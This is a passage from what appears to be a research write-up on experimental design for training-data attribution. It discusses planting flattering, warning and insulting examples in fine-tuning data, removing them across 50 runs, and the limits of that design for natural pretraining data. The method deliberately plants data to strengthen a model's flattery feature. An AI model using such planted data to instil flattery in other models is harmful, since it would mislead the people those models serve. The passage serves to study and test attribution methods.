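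The design has no runs that replace a random group of ordinary examples. The other two concepts partly serve as a control, since they involve the same number of examples, but a separate random control would take five more runs. With the correction by Vary and colleagues, the tester could instead use two seeds per dataset and test 25 datasets with the same 50 runs. That would give a better estimate of the correlation but a less certain estimate of each change.

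### What planted concepts leave out

Each planted example contains one concept, but a natural document may flatter its reader, give a warning and insult someone else. The 50 runs never reduce two concepts together, so they cannot show whether one concept changes the effect of another. Testing every combination of four doses for three concepts would take 64 datasets, or 320 runs at five seeds per dataset.

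The design also measures the combined effect of hundreds of examples. It could confirm that flattering replies strengthened the flattery feature without showing which replies mattered most, so a method could pass and still rank the individual examples badly.

Another problem is that the base model already represents flattery before fine-tuning. The runs therefore show how new data strengthen or weaken an existing feature, not which pretraining documents created it. Pretraining data contain flattery in novels, reviews, letters and many other kinds of text, so a tester cannot be sure of removing all of it. These documents also don't come paired with versions without flattery.

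Natural effects may also be too small to measure. The flattering replies make up 4 per cent of the invented dataset. If a concept made up only 0.04 per cent of it and its effect shrank in proportion, removing the concept would change the reading by about 0.018, which is less than a tenth of the noise in a comparison between two sets of five runs.

A test on small models with Steerling's concept module could use more natural data. Atlas already labels the concepts in ordinary pretraining text, so a tester could replace some of the passages that have a given label and train new models from scratch. The labels will miss some passages, and the replacements will differ from the originals in more than one property, so the tester would control the change in training data less exactly than with planted examples.
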